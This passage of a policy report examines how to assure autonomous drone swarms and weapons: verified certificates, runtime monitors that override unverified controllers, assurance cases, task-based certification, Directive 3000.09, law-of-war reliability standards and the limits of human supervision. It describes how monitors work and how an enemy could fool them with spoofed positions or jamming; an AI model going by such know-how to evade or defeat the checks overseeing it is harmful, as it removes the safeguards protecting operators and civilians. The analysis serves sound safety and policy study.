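When h reaches zero, this condition stops it from falling any further, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, gave each vehicle in a simulated convoy its own barrier function, with a condition that also depends on its neighbours. Training and verification took about 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, and did not finish for 30. They proved that the certificate for three vehicles also covers 30 or 300 if each vehicle in the larger convoy has the same dynamics and arrangement of neighbours. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) used a similar method to show that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. With this method, verification took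 about 18 minutes for 50 vehicles, while full retraining and verification did not finish within four hours.

These are large groups for neural network verification, but convoys are unusually orderly. Drones flying over a wood can crash, turn back and change neighbours. Zhou and colleagues also assumed that the vehicles share their positions and speeds, and left communication delays to future work, so the certificates do not yet cover late information.

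In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied simulated groups of five to seven drones that had learned to send one another messages. They copied each neural network into a decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, and verified the trees, which met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The calculated chance of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent.

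Checking all the drones together was practical only for groups of three. For larger groups, Farooq and Iqbal calculated the chance of a collision for each pair and added up the results. The total can overstate the risk, but it can't understate it if the figures for the pairs are right. For seven drones, which make 21 pairs, the total was 0.41 per cent, close to the 0.38 per cent they measured in simulation. Ten drones make 45 pairs, so if each pair had a 0.03 per cent chance of colliding, the total would be 1.35 per cent, and the group would fail the check even if the true risk were below the limit.

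The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time. In a mission of 200 steps, each tree would disagree with its network about four times, and any of those choices could matter. Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks in simulation and found that the safety results carried over to within 0.6 percentage points. This is useful statistical evidence about the networks, but not a proof. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) has a similar gap, because its guarantee for an exact barrier function does not transfer to the learned approximation that the aircraft use.

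Proofs are strongest for small pieces of software that rarely change. In the Pentagon's HACMS research programme, hackers with access to one part of an uncrewed helicopter's software could not reach its flight controls, because a formally verified program kept the parts separate. Engineers can apply the same idea to neural controllers by leaving the network unverified and proving the properties of a much simpler program that can override it.

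### A monitor for two drones

Suppose drones A and B fly at the same height, at up to 15 metres a second, and must stay at least 20 metres apart. Each has complex main software that nobody has fully verified, and a simple backup controller that brakes at 5 metres per second squared and then backs away. A monitor on each drone runs through these steps every half second:

1. The main software proposes a movement.
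2. The monitor assumes the worst case, in which the drones fly straight at each other until the next check and only then brake. Each drone would cover 7.5 metres before the check and 22.5 metres while braking.
3. If the drones are more than 20 + 2 × (7.5 + 22.5), or 80, metres apart, the monitor allows the movement. Otherwise it hands control to the backup.
4. The main software regains control once the drones are 100 metres apart. The extra 20 metres prevent rapid switching back and forth.

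The main software can now make any mistake without bringing the drones closer than 20 metres, provided that it cannot tamper with the monitor. This is why the Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance for software whose inner workings are hard to inspect (section 5.5.2). But the guarantee also requires accurate positions, working brakes and a neighbour that also brakes. If B keeps flying towards A after A starts to brake, they could collide in less than three seconds. An aeroplane that cannot hover needs a different backup, such as a turn, and more room to carry it out.

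The monitor must act sooner when reports are late. If B's last report is τ seconds old, B may be up to 15τ metres closer than it was then. A must therefore start braking at 80 + 15τ metres from B's last reported position.

| Age of B's report | Distance at which A must brake |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 80 metres |
| 2 seconds | 110 metres |
| 10 seconds | 230 metres |
| 1 minute | 980 metres |
| 5 minutes | 4,580 metres |

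The wood is only four kilometres wide. The drones' fallback rule lets them search for five minutes without hearing from one another, but a cautious monitor would stop them long before then. The designer can avoid this by giving each drone its own area or height band. The monitor then only has to keep each drone within its boundaries, which requires no messages. But the drones cannot help in one another's areas while the link is down.

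*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes an outdoor test of a monitor on eight small drones. Each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If two boxes overlapped, the monitor triggered an avoidance manoeuvre. A full check took about half a second, most of it broadcasting. Drones discarded any box that had expired in transit, which stopped them from relying on old information but left them with none about the sender.

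The eight drones avoided all collisions, but they flew together only six times. Those flights alone would support a reliability of only 61 per cent, so most of the confidence has to come from the calculation. Such tests are still rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on robot groups and found that only 8 per cent included outdoor experiments and 1 per cent described outdoor flights with more than three drones.

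An enemy can also exploit a monitor by broadcasting the position of a drone that does not exist, which could make real drones brake and back away. The drones would obey their separation limit but fail to search the wood. Signed messages would help, but not if the enemy had captured a drone.

### Backups that fit together

In a group of ten drones, one drone's emergency manoeuvre may put it in another's way. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) addresses this by having drones share their backup plans in advance. A leader flies a path that planners have already checked. Each follower plans to stay in formation for as long as possible and then, as its backup, join the leader's path. It commits to this plan only if the whole plan avoids obstacles and every other drone's committed plan. If it cannot find such a plan, it continues with its previous one, which already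 ends safely.

This method avoided collisions in all 100 simulated trials. The safety proof assumes that all the aircraft can communicate with each other without delay and that they take turns planning. If jamming cuts every link while no aircraft is planning, the committed plans remain compatible. Losing only some links is more dangerous, because one aircraft might switch to a new plan that only some of the others have received.

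One remedy is for A to wait until everyone has acknowledged its new plan. The others would keep clear of both the old and new paths until they heard which one A was flying. If a message went missing, A would stay on its old path. This works better than acknowledgements did for the two generals, because keeping to the old plan is safe here. The remedy takes up more airspace, and under heavy jamming the aircraft could rarely change their plans.

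Backups from different makers may be incompatible even if each passes the same test. Suppose three ground vehicles can drive 10 metres apart at 10 metres per second, and each takes half a second to react. The buyer tests every new vehicle with a reference vehicle that brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

- One maker's vehicle brakes at 8 and stops within 6.3 metres of starting to brake. The reference vehicle can follow it safely, because it needs 15 metres and has 16.3.
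- Another maker's vehicle brakes at 4 and needs 17.5 metres, including its reaction time. It can safely follow the reference vehicle, which leaves it 20 metres.
- If the slow-stopping vehicle follows the quick-stopping one, it needs 17.5 metres but has only 16.3, so it runs into the back of it.

Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* that this problem is general. They also simulated warehouse robots with 256 different rules for giving way. Only 38 of the rules worked when every robot followed the same one, and no more than five of those could all work together. For example, robots that gave way to the left collided with robots that gave way to the right.

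The proposed remedy is to accept a vehicle only if it would be compatible with every group that the reference vehicles allow. In the braking example, an acceptable vehicle brakes no harder than the reference and stops at least as soon. Adding more reference vehicles can widen the choice of acceptable vehicles, because it makes the convention clearer. A buyer of mixed swarms could therefore publish several reference drones with different lost-link behaviours, as long as those behaviours are compatible with one another.

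### The X-62A and the uncrewed wingmen

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, is the best-known military example of flying unproven software inside a safety system. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Air Force flew it 21 times with AI agents at the controls. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Pilots on board the X-62A could take over at any time, and DARPA said they had not needed to do so during the dogfights.

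The pilots and the aircraft's automatic safety limits served as monitor and backup, so engineers could try new software without first proving it safe. The Air Force handbook *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020) had recommended this approach. The flights are much weaker evidence of how the software would perform without that protection. Even 21 flights without a mistake would support a reliability of only 87 per cent, and the flights involved one autonomous aircraft, not a group.

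The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, with no pilot on board to take over. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force uses a common software architecture that separates mission software from the aircraft, so one company's software can run on another's airframe.

This separation should make assurance easier. The Department of Defense now treats the X-62A as a stand-in for testing software before moving it to the operational aircraft (section 5.3.3). It also recommends isolating flight controls from less critical code, so that changing the mission software does not require fully retesting everything else. But the Air Force does not appear to have published the limits that the wingmen's monitors enforce, or evidence of how well the monitors work.

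### When there is no safe state

The X-62A could always break off and fly home over friendly territory. In combat, a drone that hovers may be shot down, one that flies home may lead the enemy to its operators, and one that lands may let the enemy capture its software. A monitor that switches the drone to a "safe" state would then only replace one danger with another. Even without an enemy, limited manoeuvrability or a gust of wind may leave a drone with no movement that satisfies all its limits.

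The usual reply is to rank the fallbacks. A drone over the wood that loses its link might have this list:

1. Continue searching inside its own area and height band.
2. Fly home along a corridor assigned before take-off.
3. Land at the nearest of several places chosen before take-off.
4. Land immediately and erase its memory.

The monitor chooses the highest-ranked option that the drone can still complete, and checks again as the battery runs down or the wind changes. It has to abandon an option while the drone can still switch to the next one. A drone that searches until it has too little battery to get home can no longer use option 2.

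Ranking the options gives a weaker guarantee than having a single safe state, because the last option may still cause harm. Someone also has to decide in advance whether losing a drone is worse than landing it near a house. Four options for each of ten drones give about a million combinations, so the corridors and landing places have to be separate enough that most combinations need no individual check.

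The reply is persuasive for limits that a drone can control, such as staying inside a boundary or not attacking, but much less so for survival, which also depends on the enemy. Falling back to option 3 does not protect the mission either, because the group is then no longer watching the launcher.

### A small assurance case

Each proof or monitor supports only part of what a commander needs to know, and an assurance case connects the parts. In section 5.2.7 of its guidance, the Department of Defense advises engineers to start from a main claim, break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false.

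Suppose the main claim is "The group will not leave its assigned area when links are lost", and the area includes the route home. Every drone carries a monitor that makes it brake before the boundary. The case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| All ten drones carry the correct boundary | Comparison of their files before take-off | A last-minute change reaches only some of them |
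| Each drone stops in time if it knows its position | Proof of the monitor, and braking tests in the permitted wind | Stronger wind, or a motor failure near the boundary |
| **Weakest step: each drone knows its position without satellite navigation** | Flights over varied ground, with independent measurements of position | Smoke or snow confuses every camera |
| Avoiding another drone never takes a drone across the boundary | Model checking of the avoidance rules | A manoeuvre that the model leaves out |
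| The main software cannot disable the monitor | Isolation of the monitor's code, and attempts to break in | A bad update changes both |

Navigation is the weakest step because the monitor depends on it and the battlefield can disrupt it for all the drones at once. Suppose a drone's position error grows by 2 per cent of the distance it has flown since its camera last recognised a landmark. The drone needs 30 metres to check and brake, so after five kilometres without recognising a landmark it must start braking 130 metres from the boundary. A monitor can allow for this gradual drift. But if the camera mistakes one clearing for another, the drone may be 500 metres from its calculated position. The monitor will then let the drone cross the boundary, even though the monitor itself is working as its designers proved it would.

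The table also shows where more evidence would help most. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident in each of the other four claims but only 80 per cent confident in the navigation claim. The doubts add up to 24 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 76 per cent confident in the main claim, if the argument is complete. Raising confidence in navigation to 90 per cent would increase that minimum by ten percentage points, while removing all doubt about one of the other claims would increase it by only one. These percentages are partly matters of judgement, and the Department acknowledges that overall confidence in a case can be hard to assess.

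Assurance cases can also become paperwork that justifies a decision people have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for so long. A buyer can reduce this risk by paying an independent team to look for defeaters, and by rejecting any case that does not identify its weakest step.

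### Certifying one task at a time

A commander may need some of a group's abilities before the evidence for the others is ready. Task-based certification, which the Department of Defense describes in section 5.6.2, permits a system to perform specific tasks and adds more as the evidence grows. Livermore and Leonard similarly would judge autonomy for a particular task and period, not for a whole aircraft. They propose adapting the way air forces train and assess pilots, who qualify for simple tasks before harder ones.

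For the ten drones, the certificates might develop like this:

| Task | Evidence needed | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Search while linked to an operator | Proof of the boundary monitor, and 59 missions without a failure | Granted, with the operator checking every report |
| Search after losing the link | The assurance case above, and trials under jamming | Granted where navigation has worked in trials |
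| Watch the launcher from two sides without a link | Checks of the handover rule, and group trials with late messages and crashes | Granted for one software version |
| Send targets to artillery without an operator's check | Very low false-alarm rates against civilians and decoys | Withheld |

This approach matches authority to evidence more closely than a single verdict on the whole system does. It also allows a cheap drone to be used for searching without claiming that it can identify targets reliably.

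The comparison with pilots has limits, because a pilot who can recognise a vehicle in one landscape will usually recognise it in another, whereas Shaya's radar network mostly could not. A machine's certificate therefore has to state the conditions much more precisely. The Department also warns that judging complex tasks can be subjective and that realistic test scenarios take time to develop.

Certifying each task separately can miss failures that happen when drones switch tasks. A group might search well and watch well, but lose the launcher while two drones leave the search and the other eight divide up the areas those two were covering, so the switch needs its own test. The certificate also has to cover the group, because ten drones that each qualify alone may have incompatible fallbacks. If one drone receives new software or a drone from another maker joins, the certificates for shared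 tasks should lapse until someone has checked the new combination.

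## How much reliability is enough

A commander who wants the ten drones to send targets to artillery without an operator's check will be told that false alarms must first be very rare. American policy and the law of war both require some form of reliability, but neither sets a numerical threshold.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 text, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023).

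US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. Since the directive permits weapons that choose their own targets, that judgment can come before launch. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it will stay within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or ask an operator, and if jamming has cut its link to the operator, it can only break off.

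The glossary lists jamming, decoys, lost communications and unanticipated battlefield situations as causes of failure, so a maker cannot excuse a wrongful attack by blaming the fog of war. But the directive requires only that the risk of unintended attacks fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It expressly rejects the lowest possible risk as a goal, because a weapon could achieve that by never attacking anything.

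A single reliability figure would be hard to justify in a rule that covers everything from missile interceptors to armed drones, because the consequences of a mistake differ enormously. The directive ties the standard of testing to those consequences. It also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but no such thresholds appear to be public.

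Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before units receive them. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment are exempt if an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed machines. The ten drones over the wood could therefore be excluded, even though artillery may fire at targets they report, unless officials treat the drones and the guns as a single weapon system.

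It is unclear how closely projects follow the Pentagon's wider guidance on AI. Congress's auditor, the GAO, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including weapons and surveillance tools. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. The directive requires monitoring to be in place before units receive an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval.

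### Weapons review and the law of war

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews. Three duties then govern each attack. Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets. Proportionality rules out attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Precaution means doing what is feasible beforehand to verify the target and limit civilian harm.

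Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, point out that the law has never required perfect accuracy to satisfy these duties, since no weapon has it. At the other extreme, the Yugoslavia tribunal treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because nobody could aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. There is no agreed figure between these extremes, and Kwik and Van Engers urge states to consider what quantitative standard would be acceptable for opaque AI.

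They use "opaque AI" to mean systems whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasoning people cannot follow. They argue against it because its behavior is hard to predict. A commander has to estimate the harm before an attack, and can do that only by predicting how the weapon will behave. Testers cannot try every situation an opaque system may face, so some of its mistakes will be unexpected. Investigators may then be unable to find the cause, which leaves the same weakness in every copy and makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. An American court convicted a trader whose program manipulated the market, and it relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for that function. If the program had learned to manipulate the market by itself, proving his intent would have been much harder.

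Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque weapon could violate the law, even though no treaty bans opaque AI itself. In their view, a commander needs a reasonable idea of what the weapon will do in the situation at hand, but does not need to trace the software's calculations in the field. Reviewers can help by attaching conditions to the weapon's approval, much as task-based certification does.

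The philosopher Nathan Wood answers that soldiers and combat dogs are opaque too, yet can be highly reliable. This seems right for predicting harm. A commander who knows that a system misidentifies one lorry in 1,000 in the landscape where it will operate can estimate the harm without knowing why it errs. But that estimate depends entirely on the tests, and Shaya's radar network mostly failed in unfamiliar landscapes, which suggests caution about using error rates measured elsewhere. The comparison with soldiers also doesn't help with accountability, because a court can question a soldier but not an autonomous system.

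Reviewers may have little time to ask for better tests. In September 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should finish within ten days after reviewers receive the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Considering delay is fair, since troops may die waiting for a defence against drones, but ten days is only enough time to read existing evidence.

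### The doctrine and memorandum of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed it and described it in a report that NDTV republished. The doctrine states that a human currently starts each action, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

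The same document warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. It also suggests that AI could corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms. Matching reports are worth much less when the platforms make the same errors, as the two Patriot batteries did when they mistook the same Navy jet for a missile.

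When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The definition doesn't specify how likely the system must be to perform this way, or for how long, so testers would have to add both before they could fail a weapon. Robustness is even harder to demonstrate because it concerns conditions that testers have not planned for.

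The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could compress testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger such an accident on an ally's territory so that the ally would withdraw American basing rights. Average error rates would be of little use in assessing that risk, since the enemy would choose when and where to trigger the accident.

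The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should change. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to be public.

The Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems to buy in quantity, and none will be "declared ready on paper", according to an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This guards against relying on sellers' claims. But a competition only ranks the systems entered, and the best swarm may still be too dangerous to use near civilians.

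### Matching a trained person

A natural place to look for the missing number is the performance of people who already do the job. In section 5.6.1 of its testing guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends that autonomous systems meet or exceed human performance baselines. Spelled out, the argument needs four steps, of which the guidebook leaves the third unstated:

1. Armed forces already trust people who pass a known standard to do the task.
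2. Testers can measure a machine against the same standard, in the same conditions.
3. A wrongful attack is equally bad whether a person or a machine made the mistake.
4. A machine that does at least as well as a qualified person is therefore reliable enough.

The guidebook describes several problems with the second step. Human standards may not exist or may not apply to machines, some depend on an expert's opinion, and the tools for using them are still in development. Testers could compare pilots and drones by showing both the same thousand photographs of lorries and launchers. Deciding which people should set the standard for ten machines that divide up a wood under jamming is much harder, because no human crew works that way.

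Drones that match pilots' reliability on a single mission may not match it across a whole force. If both wrongly attack on one mission in 1,000, but drones are cheap enough to fly ten times as many missions, they will make about ten times as many wrongful attacks. Drones' mistakes may also come in clusters. A hundred pilots who err independently, each flying once a day, would make about a hundred wrongful attacks over 1,000 days, nearly always one at a time. A hundred drones with a shared fault, flying the same schedule, could make the same number all on one day.

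Supporters of the human baseline can reply that engineers can repair a shared fault in every drone at once, whereas each new pilot has to learn from scratch. They can also compare drones and pilots on their worst days as well as on average. Both replies are good, and they make the human baseline a useful minimum for single decisions such as identification, but not a sufficient standard for a group, particularly one whose shared fault an enemy might discover before its engineers do.

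### Units with and without the machines

In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood argues that the fair comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones, rather than between a machine and a person. He gives the example of a rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory but may jam often in a desert, where a marine who keeps the sand out will get better results than a novice. He concludes that a weapon's reliability depends on who is using it, for what task and where. This applies to autonomous weapons too, because people have to maintain them, arm them, decide where to send them and respond to jamming.

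Critics object that an unreliable machine cannot direct its attacks at military targets at all, as the principle of distinction requires. Wood replies with the example of missiles that home in on the strongest radio signal. They cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter, and near a town they will predictably attack the wrong one. Wood blames whoever fired them there and argues for restricting their use. He suggests that an autonomous weapon could clear an enemy trench without live supervision if its operators confined it to that trench for a short time, because gunners shelling the same trench also make no fresh judgement between shells.

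The comparison with shelling is persuasive about bystanders but less so about the soldiers in the trench. The law protects those who surrender, and a drone may come close enough to film a man with his hands up, which a shell cannot do.

Wood's test is closer than the human baseline to what a commander needs to know, and an army could run it as an exercise, with some units using the drones and others not, though the result would still need interpreting. Suppose a unit without drones destroys 40 launchers in 100 missions and wrongly shells two civilian vehicles, while a unit with drones destroys 95 in the same number of missions and wrongly shells three. The unit with drones does more harm per mission but less per launcher destroyed, at 3.2 civilian vehicles per hundred launchers, compared with 5. Which figure matters depends on what the surviving launchers would go on to do.

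Jamming also weakens the argument, because a skilled user can choose the time, the area and the limits but cannot help once the link is down. The more a mission depends on what happens after the link is lost, the more the comparison depends on the machines themselves.

### Fit instead of reliability

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Anthony Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College doubts that reliability is the right thing to measure. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Whether a vehicle is a launcher is a puzzle, so somebody can, at least in principle, check the machine's answer and retrain it if it was wrong. What the enemy intends to do tomorrow is a mystery. A plan based on a good guess may fail through bad luck, and another may succeed by coincidence, so counting successes is a poor way to judge the software that proposes such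 plans.

Pfaff adds that a headquarters understands a battle through many people, maps and machines together. He judges the whole arrangement by its "fit" with the situation, meaning whether it presents the relevant facts clearly, draws plausible explanations from them, and corrects itself when events prove it wrong.

The argument is strong for AI that helps commanders plan, its intended subject. Pfaff grants that reliability works reasonably well for classifiers, so the article offers little help to someone deciding whether a drone may attack what it has identified. Fit also depends on feedback between people and machines, and jamming cuts off the feedback a group would get from people.

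Pfaff compares a good system to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. That standard is reasonable for a search that can be repeated, but not for avoiding wrongful attacks, where each failure harms someone. The standard could still be useful for testing software that assigns roles or guesses where a launcher will go next, alongside a separate limit on forbidden outcomes.

### The decision to kill

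The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and wants a ban on them. For many who agree, better test results would change nothing. Their argument can be put like this:

1. Killing someone deliberately is permissible only if a responsible agent has judged that this person may be killed.
2. A machine is not a responsible agent, because it cannot answer for what it does.
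3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person to attack, no human has made that judgement about that person.
4. The killing is therefore wrong even if the target was lawful, and a lower error rate does not make it right.

Some sceptics claim instead that only people have the intuition to tell a threat from a frightened civilian. Tests could refute this prediction about what machines can do, but the argument above does not depend on machines performing badly.

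The argument's weakest premise is the first. Gunners who shell a trench do not judge each soldier in it, and few people think that all artillery is therefore forbidden. A defender can relax the premise to require only that someone choose the place and time with good knowledge of who is there. This seems more plausible, but it makes reliability matter again, because how much a commander knows about whom the weapon will attack depends on how dependably the weapon keeps to the chosen place and kind of target.

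Directive 3000.09 makes a related distinction. An operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected the target, but one who tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has not. An opponent of autonomous weapons could accept the first kind of attack and reject the second.

Another objection is that if machines made fewer mistakes than humans, more civilians would die if militaries refused to use them. The opponent can accept this and reply that some acts are wrong even when they save lives. People disagree about that in many areas besides warfare, and no trial of the machines will settle it. The opponent's argument applies only to attacks on people, so it is no reason to ground the drones searching the wood or to stop a ship's guns from shooting down an incoming missile.

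### Can a supervisor make up for an unreliable machine?

Human supervision cannot replace reliability when a group of machines has lost its link to the operator, because nobody can then stop the machines' mistakes. Directive 3000.09 does exempt certain supervised defensive weapons from senior review, but only those whose operator can intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Kwik and Van Engers explain why supervision tends to fail just when armed forces most want autonomy. A supervisor needs a communications link and time to intervene, but armed forces want machines that can work where communications do not reach or the enemy is jamming them, and that react faster than people can.

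The number of machines matters too. Suppose each drone reports a possible target every five minutes and an operator needs 40 seconds to check a report. The operator can then check at most 7.5 reports in five minutes. Suppose also that a check catches 90 per cent of mistakes and that the group acts on any unchecked report.

| Drones per operator | Reports checked | Mistakes that get through | Mistakes that get through if the link is down half the time |
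|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 8 | 94% | 16% | 58% |
| 16 | 47% | 58% | 79% |
| 40 | 19% | 83% | 92% |

These figures overstate what a real operator can do, because they assume one who never rests and works as carefully on the last report as on the first. Adding operators helps the group handle more drones but does not help with jamming. The group could instead hold back every unchecked report so that unchecked mistakes do not become attacks, but the enemy can then protect the launcher by jamming the link or setting out enough decoys to keep the operator busy.

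People also supervise less well as machines improve. Pfaff cites research by John Zerilli and colleagues which found that people's attention wanes when they only watch displays, that their skills decay, and that they come to trust systems they know to be fallible. They argue that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. This can happen, but only if the operator's loss of vigilance outweighs the machine's improvement. If a machine is wrong in 10 per cent of its reports and the operator catches 90 per cent of those errors, 1 per cent of reports lead to mistakes. If the machine's error rate falls to 2 per cent but a complacent operator catches only 40 per cent of the errors, the figure rises to 1.2 per cent. If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, at most 0.1 per cent of reports lead to mistakes, even if the operator catches nothing.

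An operator may also have no better information than the machine. A person who sees only the drone's picture of an inflatable launcher may be fooled too, just as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed the computer's label. Supervision helps most when the supervisor has another source of information, such as a list of friendly vehicles in the area.

A supervisor can make up for an unreliable machine when the communication link holds, the pace is slow and there are few machines. The groups covered in this report are meant for the opposite conditions. People can still set limits before launch, but the machines have to be reliable enough to keep to them.

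### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company, publicly disputed who decides whether a machine is reliable enough. Anthropic supplied its models to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. The company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The two sides fell out over this, according to the Bloomberg report.

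The claim that the models are not yet reliable enough is separate from the claim that humans should make the final decision. The first could stop being true as the models improve. The second might also rest on reliability, or it might be a moral view that no improvement in the models would change.

In its statement about its doctrine, the Pentagon denied that its AI selects or strikes targets by itself. It did not defend the reliability of fully autonomous weapons. If the denial is accurate, there was no such use for Anthropic's limit to prevent at the time, and the disagreement was mainly about the future and who may set the limit.

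The White House memorandum supports the government's position on that point without naming Anthropic. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They may grant waivers of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

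The government has a serious argument. A supplier that can switch off its software in the middle of a war is a common cause of failure for every unit using it, and commanders answer to elected officials, while companies do not. But a limit written into a contract beforehand is different because the buyer can plan around it. The supplier may also know more than anyone else about where its model fails. A rule that penalizes companies for admitting that a product is unsuitable for some task could leave the Pentagon with less information about reliability.

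A test could settle part of the disagreement. For example, the two sides could agree that the software must examine six million civilian vehicles, in conditions like those it will meet in use, without calling any of them a target. This would show whether it met the limit of one false report in 10,000 missions. If Anthropic's objection to removing people from the final decision is moral, passing the test would not answer it.
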